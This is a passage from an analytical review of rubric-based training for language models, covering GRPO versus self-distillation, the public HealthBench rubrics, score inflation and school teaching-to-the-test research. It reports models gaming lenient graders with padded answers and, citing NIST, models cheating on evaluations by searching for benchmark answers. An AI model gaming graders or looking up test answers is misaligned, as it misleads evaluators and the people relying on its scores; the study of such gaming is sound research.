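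A better grader removed GRPO's disadvantage in score. When Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, GRPO scored 36.7 on RubricHub's medical questions, compared with 36.8 for distillation, and 39.2 in science, compared with 35.9. GRPO's answers were still longer, at about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words), while distillation's were about 700 in medicine and 900 in science. The claim audit covered only the run with the weak grader, so it can't show how much a better grader would have reduced the difference in false claims.

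Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026), in *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, avoided the mismatch between graders by using GPT-4.1 for both GRPO's rewards and the final scores. They trained on 2,000 HealthBench conversations. In distillation, the teacher's prompt included the physicians' criteria. Distillation beat GRPO on all three models. They also scored accuracy separately on the hardest HealthBench conversations. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 0.043 to 0.008 after GRPO and to 0.038 after distillation. For Qwen2.5-14B, GRPO left accuracy unchanged at about 0.105, and distillation raised it to 0.156.

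Those results agree with the claim audit, but GRPO hardly worked in this experiment. It raised the 7B model's overall HealthBench score by only 2.4 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's. Rezaei and colleagues' GRPO run gained 9.4 points with a closely related setup and six times as many questions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that distillation can learn from a small set of rubrics than it is for any claim about gaming.

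*RISED* (2026) combines the two methods by adding the distillation loss to GRPO's, so the policy learns from both a score and a teacher. The teacher sees only the criteria for what an answer should contain. The criteria for faults help guide the answers the policy writes during training and are not used afterward. Adding a score brings back the incentive to exploit whatever produces it, and the strength of that incentive depends on the relative weight of the two losses.

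### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues used the same comparison to monitor ordinary GRPO training. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how likely the policy would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is

Δ = average of [ℓ(answer | question) − ℓ(answer | question, rubric)]

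where ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives each word, averaged over the answer. The gap is normally negative, because the answers are more likely with the rubric that produced them. If Δ is −0.3, for example, the average word is about 1.35 times as likely with the rubric as without it. As Δ approaches zero, the policy's ordinary answers come to resemble the ones it would write if it could see the rubric.

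Within each of the four main runs, Δ had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the independent panel's score. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate strongly even if they are barely related, so the turning points are more informative. With the weak training grader, Δ peaked partway through and then leveled off or fell, at about the time the panel's score stopped improving. The training grader's own score kept rising until the end of training or close to it. For the 7B and 14B medical policies, Δ and the panel's score peaked at the same checkpoint, and for the 32B policy they peaked 75 steps apart. A developer who stopped training at the peak of Δ would have had a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, without paying for a panel.

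For the two runs with the weak grader, Mahmoud and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the gap closed because the answers written with the rubric got worse. The panel's scores for those answers stayed at or above the untrained model's level throughout training. Length doesn't explain the pattern either, because the gap stopped closing in the runs where answers grew most. Those were the runs with the weak grader, and in medicine the answers grew to 4.1 times their original length.

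In these results, reading the rubric seems to lead models mainly to cover the listed items rather than to use tricks aimed at a weak grader, at least when the models are untrained or were trained without seeing the rubric. If the rubric-reading answers had consisted mostly of vague phrases that a lenient grader accepts, a policy learning to write such phrases should have moved closer to them. Instead, that policy stopped getting closer as its undeserved credit grew. The panel also gave the rubric-reading answers high marks, so they must have contained most of what the criteria asked for.

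However, the panel's score is itself a rubric score, so it can't reveal padding or errors the rubric doesn't list. In the medical run with the strong grader, Δ kept improving until the last checkpoint, yet judges who had no rubric usually preferred the untrained model. The policy was getting closer to the answers it would write with the rubric while its answers were getting worse overall. The answers written with the rubric may have the same faults, or the policy may have acquired them separately. Having judges without a rubric compare those answers with ordinary ones would help to settle this, but Mahmoud and colleagues report no such test. They also didn't reward any policy for answers written with the rubric in its prompt, and that training might change how the policy reads the rubric.

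### Habits the teacher can pass on

A teacher can lead the policy to imitate knowledge that the policy doesn't have. According to a rule that Robert and Qader take from robotics, giving the teacher privileged information is safe if the policy can infer that information from the inputs it will have in use. Otherwise, the policy can only learn to guess. For example, a driving program with a full map of its surroundings can train one that has only a camera, because the camera shows most of what matters.

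For the feverish child, the policy can calculate 240 mg from the child's weight if it has learned the usual dose per kilogram. It can't work out the earlier criterion's figure of about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate unless it has learned why doctors give less than the standard formula suggests. Even if it hasn't, distillation makes "150" more likely at that point in the answer. The policy may then learn to state such a figure confidently for patients who need a different one. This could explain some of the added false claims, although the audit didn't trace them to particular criteria.

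The teacher can also fail to use the rubric. *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026) deals with this by having the teacher write a full answer to each question before training. A grader checks the answers, and a question stays in the training set only if the teacher's answer covers every rubric item. This filter removes questions on which the teacher would guide the policy badly, but it again lets a grader's errors affect the choice of data.

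A policy trained to match the teacher's reasoning can also learn to cite a rubric it has never seen. In Rezaei and colleagues' experiment, the Qwen3 models often worked through the rubric in their reasoning, with remarks such as "That's criterion 2," even though they were told not to refer to it. A keyword search found explicit references in 70% of the 4B model's reasoning and 73% of the 8B model's, compared with less than 1% when there was no rubric in the prompt. Rezaei and colleagues therefore computed the loss only on the final answer, which improved scores by 2 to 4 points.

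Studies of mathematics have found that a well-informed teacher can also train away hesitation. At the start of training, the policy and the teacher are the same model, so the push toward a word v depends on

log [P(v | question, privileged text, answer so far) / P(v | question, answer so far)]

which is positive for words that the privileged text makes more likely and negative for words it makes less likely. A model that already has the solution has less use for words such as "wait" and "maybe," so training makes them rarer. The student, which doesn't have the solution, may need them to notice its own mistakes. Robert and Qader describe a study by Kaur and colleagues in which self-distillation lowered the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 17% in relative terms, though it helped models that answer directly.

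Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, found the same push against "wait," "but" and "check," though they doubt that it causes the damage. The push appeared both when the student practiced on short direct answers, which improved its results, and when it practiced on long reasoning, which made them worse. Reducing the loss on those words also hardly changed how often the student used them.

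No one appears to have measured this effect with rubrics. Leaving the reasoning out of the loss should protect the reasoning from direct pressure, but a final answer can also need to express uncertainty. For example, when a parent writes only that a baby has a fever, a good reply asks for the missing facts. A teacher that sees a detailed rubric may have less reason to ask, and the policy could learn not to ask either.

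Self-distillation can also narrow the range of answers, as can GRPO. Robert and Qader report that in one experiment self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. Showing the teacher a rubric should narrow the range less than showing it one worked solution, since many different answers can satisfy a rubric.

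How much a policy picks up, good or bad, also depends on whether the teacher changes. Rezaei and colleagues froze theirs, while Bablani and colleagues moved it slowly toward the policy in some runs. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) compared such choices in 1,200 runs with reference answers as the privileged text. Letting the teacher follow the policy helped learning up to a point and then hurt it, and the best rate differed between tasks. A moving teacher can improve along with the policy, but it can also pick up the policy's bad habits and teach them back. A frozen teacher can't pick them up, which may help explain why false claims nearly doubled under Rezaei and colleagues' method but rose even more under GRPO.

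### Rubrics compared with worked solutions

Rubrics have usually worked better than reference answers as privileged text for open-ended questions, even though a reference answer contains more of the solution. Bablani and colleagues compared the two on HealthBench. The scores are percentages, and each distillation column gives the best of four training setups.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Teacher reads a reference answer | Teacher reads the rubric |
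| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.9 | 19.3 | 17.2 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.1 | 11.6 | 13.4 | 21.3 |

Bablani and colleagues attribute the rubric's advantage over a reference answer to where each text changes the teacher's probabilities. A reference answer changes them strongly on the text of that same answer, but the policy usually writes something else. On the policy's own answers, the divergence between teacher and policy was 0.33 with a rubric and 0.19 with a reference answer. On the reference answer itself, it was 0.31 with a rubric and 1.67 with a reference answer. When they trained the policy on answers written by the teacher, the rubric's advantage disappeared (15.4 against 15.6), and the policy did no better than the untrained model with either text.

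In a second experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on RubricHub's science questions and tested it on ResearchQA. The model scored 66.6 when its teacher had read the rubric and 64.2 when its teacher had read a reference answer, up from 57.4. Rezaei and colleagues found a similar difference of 2 to 3 points in medicine, although their reference answers came from the same small model. All these tests use rubrics for scoring, which may favor a teacher that has read rubrics of the same kind.

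In *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) included tests with fixed answers and found a smaller difference. They also tried giving the teacher the wrong rubric. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average score on six science and reasoning benchmarks and its score on the one that uses RubricHub.

| What the teacher read | Average of six | RubricHub |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 65.9 | 50.8 |
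| Reference answer | 69.7 | 54.5 |
| Rubric from another question | 70.0 | 54.8 |
| The same general rubric for every question | 69.9 | 55.6 |
| Half of the question's own rubric | 70.2 | 55.7 |
| The question's own rubric | 70.6 | 55.7 |

Showing the teacher a rubric for an unrelated question produced 4.1 of the 4.7 points gained. On RubricHub, a question's own rubric did only 0.1 points better than a general one. The policy must have mostly learned a way of answering that the teacher uses when shown any list of criteria, and little about what each question required.

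Mathematics studies have found the same with worked solutions. In Shrestha and Tessier (2026), *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Qwen3-8B averaged 35.6 on four sets of problems before training. It averaged 59.5 after learning from a teacher with the correct solutions, and 67.6 when the teacher had solutions to other problems instead. A teacher that could reason at length did slightly better with no solution (60.3) than with the correct one (59.4). Shrestha and Tessier conclude that we can't tell from better scores alone what the privileged text contributed to the student's learning. Zhang, Chow and colleagues also got much of their improvement without any privileged text, and the best type of solution added only 1.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B.

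Less detailed text can work better than a full solution. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a short hint, such as the name of a method or the type of problem. The best hints beat full solutions by 1.4 points for a 4B model and 1.6 for an 8B model, but the full solution remained best for a 1.7B model. Robert and Qader accordingly rank rubrics among the safer kinds of privileged text, since a rubric lists what an answer should achieve without fixing how to achieve it. They warn that the evidence only partly supports this ranking, and a mark scheme that states the dose is closer to a solution than to a hint.

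The results with mismatched rubrics are partly reassuring about gaming. A policy that gains almost as much from the wrong rubric can't be relying mainly on the facts in the right one, so distillation probably leaks little of a mark scheme's content. It does pass on the general style of an answer written to satisfy a list. That style may include useful thoroughness, but also a habit of adding extra items whether or not the model knows enough to get them right.

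## Publishing the rubric: HealthBench and other public criteria

Any developer can train on a public rubric, and a policy may encounter the criteria even if its developer never puts them in a prompt. HealthBench is a good test case because OpenAI published the full rubrics, and other groups have since used them to train and test models.

### What OpenAI released

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or clinician. Models generated some of them, and others came from people trying to make models fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. OpenAI then selected conversations for difficulty. They cover 26 medical specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The rubrics come from 262 physicians who have practiced in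 60 countries and contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a version of the test that anyone can run, groups the criteria by what they assess. Completeness accounts for 39%, accuracy for 33%, awareness of context (such as noticing that a fact is missing) for 16%, communication for 8%, and following instructions for 4%.

Inspect Evals illustrates the scoring with a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who is about to start insulin and fears both needles and low blood sugar. An answer earns 5 points for explaining why she needs insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles, and 4 for telling her to ask her doctor about the dose. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. The score is the total divided by the 22 positive points. An answer that covers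 everything but invents a clinical fact therefore scores 14/22 (0.64), higher than the 9/22 (0.41) for an answer that invents nothing but omits safety monitoring and her fear of needles.

OpenAI also released two smaller sets. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations that test 34 important behaviors on which physicians strongly agreed. A further file contains about 61,000 physician verdicts on whether answers met particular criteria, so anyone can check how well a grader agrees with physicians.

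Physicians who answered the questions without AI scored 0.13. With help from September 2024 models they scored 0.31, and with help from April 2025 models they scored 0.48, about the same as those models alone (0.49). The physicians working without AI probably scored low because they wrote shorter replies and left out things that the rubric lists, since they are unlikely to know so much less medicine than a 2024 chatbot. The score therefore partly measures writing style.

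### Adjusting for length, and a newer test

OpenAI acknowledged this problem in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) warns that developers can use long answers "to artificially increase scores" without making them more useful. OpenAI therefore ran several of its models at different levels of verbosity, estimated how much the score rose with length, and began subtracting that amount:

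adjusted score = raw score − c × (L − 2,000) / 500

L is the length of the answer in characters. The penalty c is 2.99 points for HealthBench, 3.92 for HealthBench Hard and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points. The 10,890-character reply to "My baby has a fever" would lose 53 points on HealthBench but fewer than 4 on HealthBench Consensus, where extra length hardly raises the score.

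The adjustment removes the average benefit of writing more. It doesn't penalize specific faults, so a short answer that recommends a cold bath would lose no points. It also assumes that other developers' models gain from length at the same rate as OpenAI's.

OpenAI has since added HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases in which clinicians ask a model for help with their work. Each case has its own physician-written rubric (*InclusionMed*, 2026). The penalty on this test is 1.47 points per 500 characters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores on all four tests. The table shows the adjusted score, with the raw score in parentheses.

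| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | 56.5 (58.4) | 57.0 (55.6) | 58.3 (56.9) |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 (33.8) | 33.1 (31.1) | 36.6 (34.2) |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 (95.7) | 95.5 (95.3) | 95.5 (95.4) |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 (57.2) | 60.5 (64.1) | 64.7 (68.2) |

On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.5 scores higher than both newer models before the adjustment and lower than both after it. The three models are within two points of each other, and OpenAI believes the test is approaching a noise ceiling, where remaining differences mostly reflect grading errors. OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional instead, because gains on that test have been much better predictors of gains on other tests that OpenAI keeps out of training.

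GPT-6 Astra's 64.7 was the highest score on HealthBench Professional in September 2026. The launch comparison in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 60.9 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.1. OpenAI tested the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 as the grader.

OpenAI doesn't mention the length penalty in the prompts it gives the models, so in that sense the penalty is a hidden criterion. But its exact size is public, so a developer could build it into a training reward.

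### How a published rubric reaches a policy

A published rubric affects a model most directly when it is used as a training reward, as Zhou and colleagues did when they trained their medical models on HealthBench. The 500 test conversations were new to those models, but physicians from the same group had written the rubrics for both the training and test conversations, and the 34 consensus behaviors recur across thousands of conversations. A model can therefore learn what these physicians tend to ask for and apply it to questions it has never seen.

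Publishing the grading instructions also shows where the grader will be lenient. Zhou and colleagues used OpenAI's instructions for both the reward and the final test. Under them, an answer doesn't have to include every example that a criterion introduces with "such as." One criterion requires the answer to say that iron tablets can cause stomach problems "such as nausea, vomiting, and constipation," but an answer that mentions only cramps still passes. The rule is sensible, since a doctor would accept cramps too, but a developer who knows it can teach a policy to name just one plausible item per category.

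A policy can also learn a rubric as ordinary text during pretraining on web pages. Removing OpenAI's own files from the training data might not prevent this, because papers and documentation quote the criteria and instructions. The policy probably retains little from seeing a criterion about a particular patient once, but it is more likely to learn general standards, since similar ones appear in many rubrics and in much ordinary medical writing.

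Even if developers don't train a model on a rubric, the rubric can influence the model if they use its scores to choose which version to keep. OpenAI's *Improving Health Intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) says the company uses HealthBench and HealthBench Professional to measure progress on ChatGPT's health answers. Choosing the best-scoring version inflates the score even when all the versions are equally good. In Inspect Evals' runs on 250 conversations, the standard error was about 2 points, which implies about 1.4 points on 500. If a developer tested 20 equally good versions on 500 conversations and their errors were independent, the best score would be about 2.6 points too high on average. The real bias should be smaller because the versions answer the same questions and so share some of the error. On all 5,000 conversations, it would be less than a point.

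Finally, a model with internet access can find the rubric during the test. In late 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed several cases of models cheating on evaluations. In one, Scale AI caught models using search tools to look up benchmark answers. When it blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. NIST doesn't specify whether that figure covers all the questions or only those whose answers the models had found, so we can't tell from it how much of a typical score came from searching. Blocking the site could also have cut off legitimate sources. In another case, agents fixing bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, searched the project's history and found information from after the bug was fixed.

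Finding the rubric for an open-ended question is equivalent to looking up the answer. It could raise a model's score a great deal, since untrained models scored much higher when Rezaei and colleagues put the rubric in their prompts. NIST counts such a search as cheating even if the prompt doesn't forbid it, because what matters for measurement is whether the solution violates the evaluator's intent.

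### Do HealthBench gains carry over to other medical tests?

Score inflation is a rise in a test score that exceeds the rise in what the test is meant to measure. Education researchers look for it by comparing students' scores on the test their teachers prepared them for with their scores on another test of the same subject. Zhou and colleagues made a similar comparison possible by also testing each medical model on LLMEval-Med, a separate clinical benchmark, and on two multiple-choice exams. GPT-4.1 graded the answers on both HealthBench-500 and LLMEval-Med. The table compares the team's strongest model, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, with two OpenAI models.

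| Model | HealthBench-500 | LLMEval-Med | MedQA | MedMCQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B, before training | 46.9 | 71.5 | 84.2 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-30B, after training | 61.1 | 73.2 | 84.8 | 71.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.9 | 71.2 | 92.4 | 80.0 |
| o3 | 59.8 | 78.9 | 96.0 | 84.7 |

Training raised the model's HealthBench score by 14.2 points, its LLMEval-Med score by 1.7, and its MedQA and MedMCQA scores by 0.6 each. Zhou and colleagues point out that they trained on open-ended tasks, whereas MedQA and MedMCQA are multiple-choice exams, included only to show that the training carries over to other kinds of task. That is a reasonable explanation for the small gains on the exams, since learning to write fuller answers shouldn't help much with picking an option.

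It doesn't explain the small gain on LLMEval-Med. Before training, the Qwen model was about level with GPT-4.1 on both graded tests. The more capable o3 beats GPT-4.1 by 11.9 points on HealthBench and 7.7 on LLMEval-Med. The trained Qwen model beats GPT-4.1 by 13.2 and 2.0 points, which puts it ahead of o3 on HealthBench but nearly 6 points behind on LLMEval-Med. Two reference models provide only limited evidence of how the scales compare, but the pattern suggests that much of the gain was specific to HealthBench.

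The trained model's 61.1 is also higher than GPT-6 Astra's later score of 56.9 on the full benchmark, before the length adjustment. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI has since updated its scoring code, Astra's answers are short, and the 500 conversations are only a sample. Even so, the higher score isn't a good reason to conclude that a small open model from 2025 gives better medical advice than Astra.

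Weaker models gained much more on LLMEval-Med. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved by 33.0 points on HealthBench and 17.3 on LLMEval-Med, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 33.5 and 16.1. These models probably had more basic habits to learn, such as answering every part of a question, which help on both tests.

The same experiments offer some evidence on whether showing the rubric makes the gains more specific to the test. The table shows how much training improved Qwen2.5-7B.

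| Rubric during training | HealthBench-500, instruction-tuned | LLMEval-Med, instruction-tuned | HealthBench-500, base | LLMEval-Med, base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden | +28.6 | +8.5 | +33.5 | +18.3 |
| Always shown | +13.4 | +8.1 | +13.2 | +16.2 |
| Shown, then withdrawn | +33.0 | +17.3 | +37.8 | +19.7 |

Compared with hiding the rubric, showing it throughout training cut the HealthBench gain by more than half but hardly changed the gain on LLMEval-Med. If seeing the criteria had taught the policy to target HealthBench and neglect medicine in general, the LLMEval-Med gain should have shrunk more than the HealthBench gain. Withdrawing the rubric increased the gains on both tests. These results count against the idea that a policy needs to read the rubric to produce inflated scores, or that reading it makes the inflation worse, but they aren't conclusive because GPT-4.1 graded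 both tests and could have rewarded the same padding on each.

When Zhou and colleagues tested the health-trained 7B model outside medicine, it gained 10.6 points on one writing benchmark but lost 2.3 on another and 3.0 on a test of following instructions. Their better writing results come from separate models, which they trained on writing tasks with rubrics generated by GPT-4.1.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar gap between HealthBench and MedQA in models trained on RubricHub. After hidden-rubric training, Qwen3-4B gained 5.8 points on HealthBench and lost 2.6 on MedQA. With Zhou and colleagues' scaffolding, it gained 5.8 and lost 3.2. The gap was largest after training the model to copy the example answers released with RubricHub, without any reinforcement learning. It then gained 9.1 points on HealthBench and lost 5.7 on MedQA. Qwen3-8B lost much less on MedQA, 0.2 points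 after hidden-rubric training and 1.2 after copying.

None of these runs used HealthBench's rubrics for training, so a gain on HealthBench without one on MedQA doesn't prove that a developer exploited the published criteria. Practice at writing the long, thorough answers that most medical rubrics reward can produce the same pattern. The drop in scores on the physicians' consensus criteria was a better warning sign in that study, because those criteria apply to the same kind of open-ended answer.

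### Arguments for publishing and for withholding

Publishing a rubric lets clinicians raise objections that they couldn't raise from a score alone. *ClinConsensus* objects that HealthBench's physicians wrote in English for a global audience and that HealthBench doesn't cover guidelines specific to China. *ClinConsensus* therefore uses cases and criteria based on Chinese practice. Unlike HealthBench, it gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria.

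Publication also lets others check the results, and Inspect Evals' reruns differed sharply from some of OpenAI's figures. On HealthBench Hard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205, compared with 0.02 in OpenAI's paper, and o1 scored 0.180 instead of 0.08. But the reruns gave worse results on the consensus criteria, where o1's error rate was 20% instead of 8%. Inspect Evals ran only 250 conversations for each, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance. Their cause isn't clear. Inspect Evals graded with GPT-4o-mini, while OpenAI used GPT-4.1. When Inspect Evals compared three other graders with the physicians' verdicts, it found no statistically significant difference between them, but the three didn't include GPT-4.1.

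Public criteria have also supplied some of the best evidence of gaming. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used physicians' criteria held out of training to show where its policy was getting worse. Judges who saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, but a preference alone doesn't show what went wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues needed the full text of HealthBench to measure how much of its weight goes to criteria that reward the mere presence of content.

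Zhou and colleagues argue that open rubrics help smaller developers, and they call for more investment in them across many fields, since few groups can recruit 262 physicians. A developer without medical staff can learn from HealthBench that a good reply asks for missing information or makes an emergency referral easy to see. But using the criteria this way can also inflate the developer's score.

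The argument for withholding rubrics is that scores become less informative once developers and models have access to the answers. NIST warns that loopholes can make a test stop measuring what evaluators think it measures, and can penalize models that follow the evaluator's intent. Similarly, a developer that keeps HealthBench out of its training data will look worse than an equally good competitor that trains on it, and a reader of the two scores can't tell why. NIST's examples of models looking up answers are a reason to keep at least some rubrics off the web, though NIST itself doesn't recommend keeping them secret.

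OpenAI does both. It publishes HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, and uses unpublished tests to judge which of the two is still informative.

### Publishing part of the rubric

One compromise is to publish the general standards and keep the questions and mark schemes private. For HealthBench, this could mean publishing the 34 consensus behaviors and withholding the criteria that name a particular patient's drug or dose. Physicians could still object to the standards, and developers would know what good care requires, but a model would have to work out the dose. The drawback is that general standards are the easiest to satisfy with a stock phrase. A private mark scheme would help to catch a model that does this, since the phrase wouldn't contain the right dose.

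Publishing only some of each question's criteria would probably protect the test less well. To test how well training copes with flawed rubrics, Zhou and colleagues randomly deleted half the criteria from every training rubric, then scored the policy on complete rubrics for the 500 held-out conversations. With a hidden rubric, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score rose from 23.4 to 43.2, compared with 52.0 when it trained on all the criteria. With scaffolding, it reached 48.1 instead of 56.4. Half the criteria therefore produced 69% of the full gain with a hidden rubric and 75% with scaffolding. Part of that gain is real learning, but a developer who wanted to raise the score could get most of the increase by training on the public half. Deleting half the criteria lowered the LLMEval-Med score by only 1.7 points with a hidden rubric and by 6.7 with scaffolding.

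Evaluators can also replace old items with new ones. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, a security benchmark without rubrics that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models might have seen the older flaws in training, so it built another version from flaws found between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on the new version. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. These drops are an upper limit on the effect of prior exposure, because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit. To check this, an evaluator could test a model trained before the older flaws became public. If it also did much worse on the new version, the new items must be harder.

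Splitting a benchmark into public and private items allows a cleaner comparison, as long as the two parts are equally difficult. If training raises the public score by 14 points and the private score by 4, about 10 points of the public gain probably come from having seen the public items. But this comparison only detects whether a model has learned particular questions or mark schemes. Zhou and colleagues' test set was already private, since their models never trained on its 500 conversations. The 30B model still gained 14.2 points on it, compared with 1.7 on LLMEval-Med. A private set written by the same physicians, with the same grading instructions, would probably have shown a large gain too.

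The private set can detect a policy that has adapted to the physicians' way of writing rubrics only if the set has different authors. Preferably, it would also use a different grading method, such as having doctors compare whole answers without a rubric.

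## Teaching to the test: known tests and shared rubrics in schools

For decades, education researchers have compared rising scores on one test with scores on a second test written by different people. They usually find that when teachers can predict what will be on a test, scores rise more than students' knowledge does. Other studies usually find that students' work improves when they receive the grading criteria before an assignment. These findings seem to have opposite implications for showing a model the rubric.

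### Checking one test against another

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, checked scores on high-stakes tests, which have consequences for students, teachers or schools, in a large, poor urban school district. The district gave a commercial multiple-choice test, Test C, until 1986 and then switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990, the researchers gave Test C again to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. The table shows the median school's mathematics score in grade equivalents, where 3.7 is average for the spring of third grade and each tenth of a point is a month of school.

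| Year | Test | Given by | Median school |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1986 | C | District | 4.25 |
| 1987 | B | District | 3.7 |
| 1990 | B | District | 4.3 |
| 1990 | C | Researchers | 3.83 |

Scores dropped by half a school year when Test B replaced Test C, partly because Test B had tougher national norms, but they recovered within three years. On Test C, however, the schools now scored four months lower than in 1986. When Test C was rescored on more recent norms, the median school scored about six months lower on it than on Test B. About 750 students took both tests in 1990, and their median score was at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B and the 51st on Test C.

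Students may try less hard on a test that doesn't count. To check this, the researchers gave another group a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind. The median student scored at the 78th percentile in mathematics on both forms, so low effort probably explains little of the gap. However, recent practice could have hidden some loss of effort.

The parallel form also shows that teachers had prepared students for the kind of question on Test B, rather than simply drilling the exact questions. New questions of that kind therefore couldn't reveal the problem.

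The results in reading were less consistent. Scores fell by eight months when the test changed and hardly recovered, but in 1990 the students who took both tests did about equally well on each. In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critic of this research also objects that nobody outside the project knows which district or tests it used. Koretz and colleagues had promised confidentiality because districts considered the study politically risky, and one district withdrew weeks before testing. Later studies named their locations.

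In Texas, scores on the state test, known as TAAS, rose so fast in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle." Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000), in *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, compared these gains with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has no consequences for schools. They expressed each gain as an effect size:

d = (later mean − earlier mean) / standard deviation

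Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of color, similar to the national gains. Gains on the state test ranged from 0.31 to 0.49. The gap between white and Black students shrank on the state test but grew slightly on NAEP.

Some of the difference could come from what the tests cover, because NAEP follows a national framework and TAAS follows the state's curriculum. Klein and colleagues consider narrow test preparation a plausible cause, though they don't claim to know. Texas released its questions after every exam, and each year's exam closely resembled the last.

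They also gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools. Students who did well on the state mathematics test tended to do well on a separate mathematics test with open-ended questions (a correlation of 0.46). The correlation between school averages on these two tests was only 0.02, although school averages on the three other tests were closely correlated with each other. We would expect this pattern if some schools prepared much harder for the state test than others. The schools weren't a representative sample, though, and the researchers were reluctant to draw conclusions from them.

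### What produced the gains

Chicago offers the most detailed evidence on where such gains come from. Starting in the 1996–97 school year, students in third, sixth and eighth grade had to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills to move up a grade. The district put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their students met national norms in reading. Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, found that the policy raised scores by about 0.35 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.25 in reading, compared with other Midwestern cities.

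Students also took a low-stakes state test. Scores on that test were rising before the policy and kept rising afterward, but without a comparable jump. The 2005 published version of *Accountability, incentives and behavior* limits this finding to younger students.

Because Chicago had reused one form of the Iowa test, Jacob could compare how students answered identical questions before and after the policy began. In mathematics, the share of correct answers rose 3.9 percentage points on basic skills such as computation, which the Iowa test emphasizes, but only 1.7 points on estimation, data interpretation and problem solving. Students made little or no progress on multi-step word problems.

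Reading scores rose about equally on every type of question, but they rose more toward the end of the test, by 6.7 points on the last fifth of the questions compared with 3.6 on the first fifth. Jacob infers that students kept concentrating for longer. Part of the gain therefore came from effort, and that part would disappear on a test that students didn't care about, even if their teachers had done no special preparation.

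Teachers in Kentucky gave a similar account of their state's test. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, found that teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills. In 1998, Koretz and Barron examined the scores themselves in *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, which Klein and colleagues cite as evidence of score inflation. Koretz and Barron also found, as Jacob notes, that elementary teachers in Kentucky spent more time on mathematics or science in the grades where the state tested that subject.

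Predictable tests can have this effect even if nobody sees the questions in advance. Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, found that students did better on questions about standards that had made up a larger part of the state test in earlier years. The researchers take this as a sign that teachers focused on the skills they expected to be tested.

Such preparation can involve real learning and still inflate the score. Suppose third-grade mathematics consists of 100 skills, and the test covers the same 20 every year. A class knows 50 of the 100, including 10 of the 20 on the test, and the teacher spends the year on the other 10 tested skills. The class's test score rises from 50% to 100%, but its knowledge of the subject rises only from 50% to 60%, so 40 of the 50 points gained are inflation. If the students forgot 10 untested skills in the meantime, their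 overall knowledge didn't increase at all.

Koretz and colleagues distinguish preparation that builds the broad knowledge a test is supposed to measure from preparation that covers only what is peculiar to its questions. Supporters of high-stakes testing defend the first kind, but the score gaps between tests suggest that schools did a lot of the second. The same lesson can mix both. *Does test preparation mean low quality instruction* (Blazar and Pollard, 2017) found that test preparation was less strongly related to poor mathematics teaching than the usual warnings suggest.

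### Giving students the grading criteria

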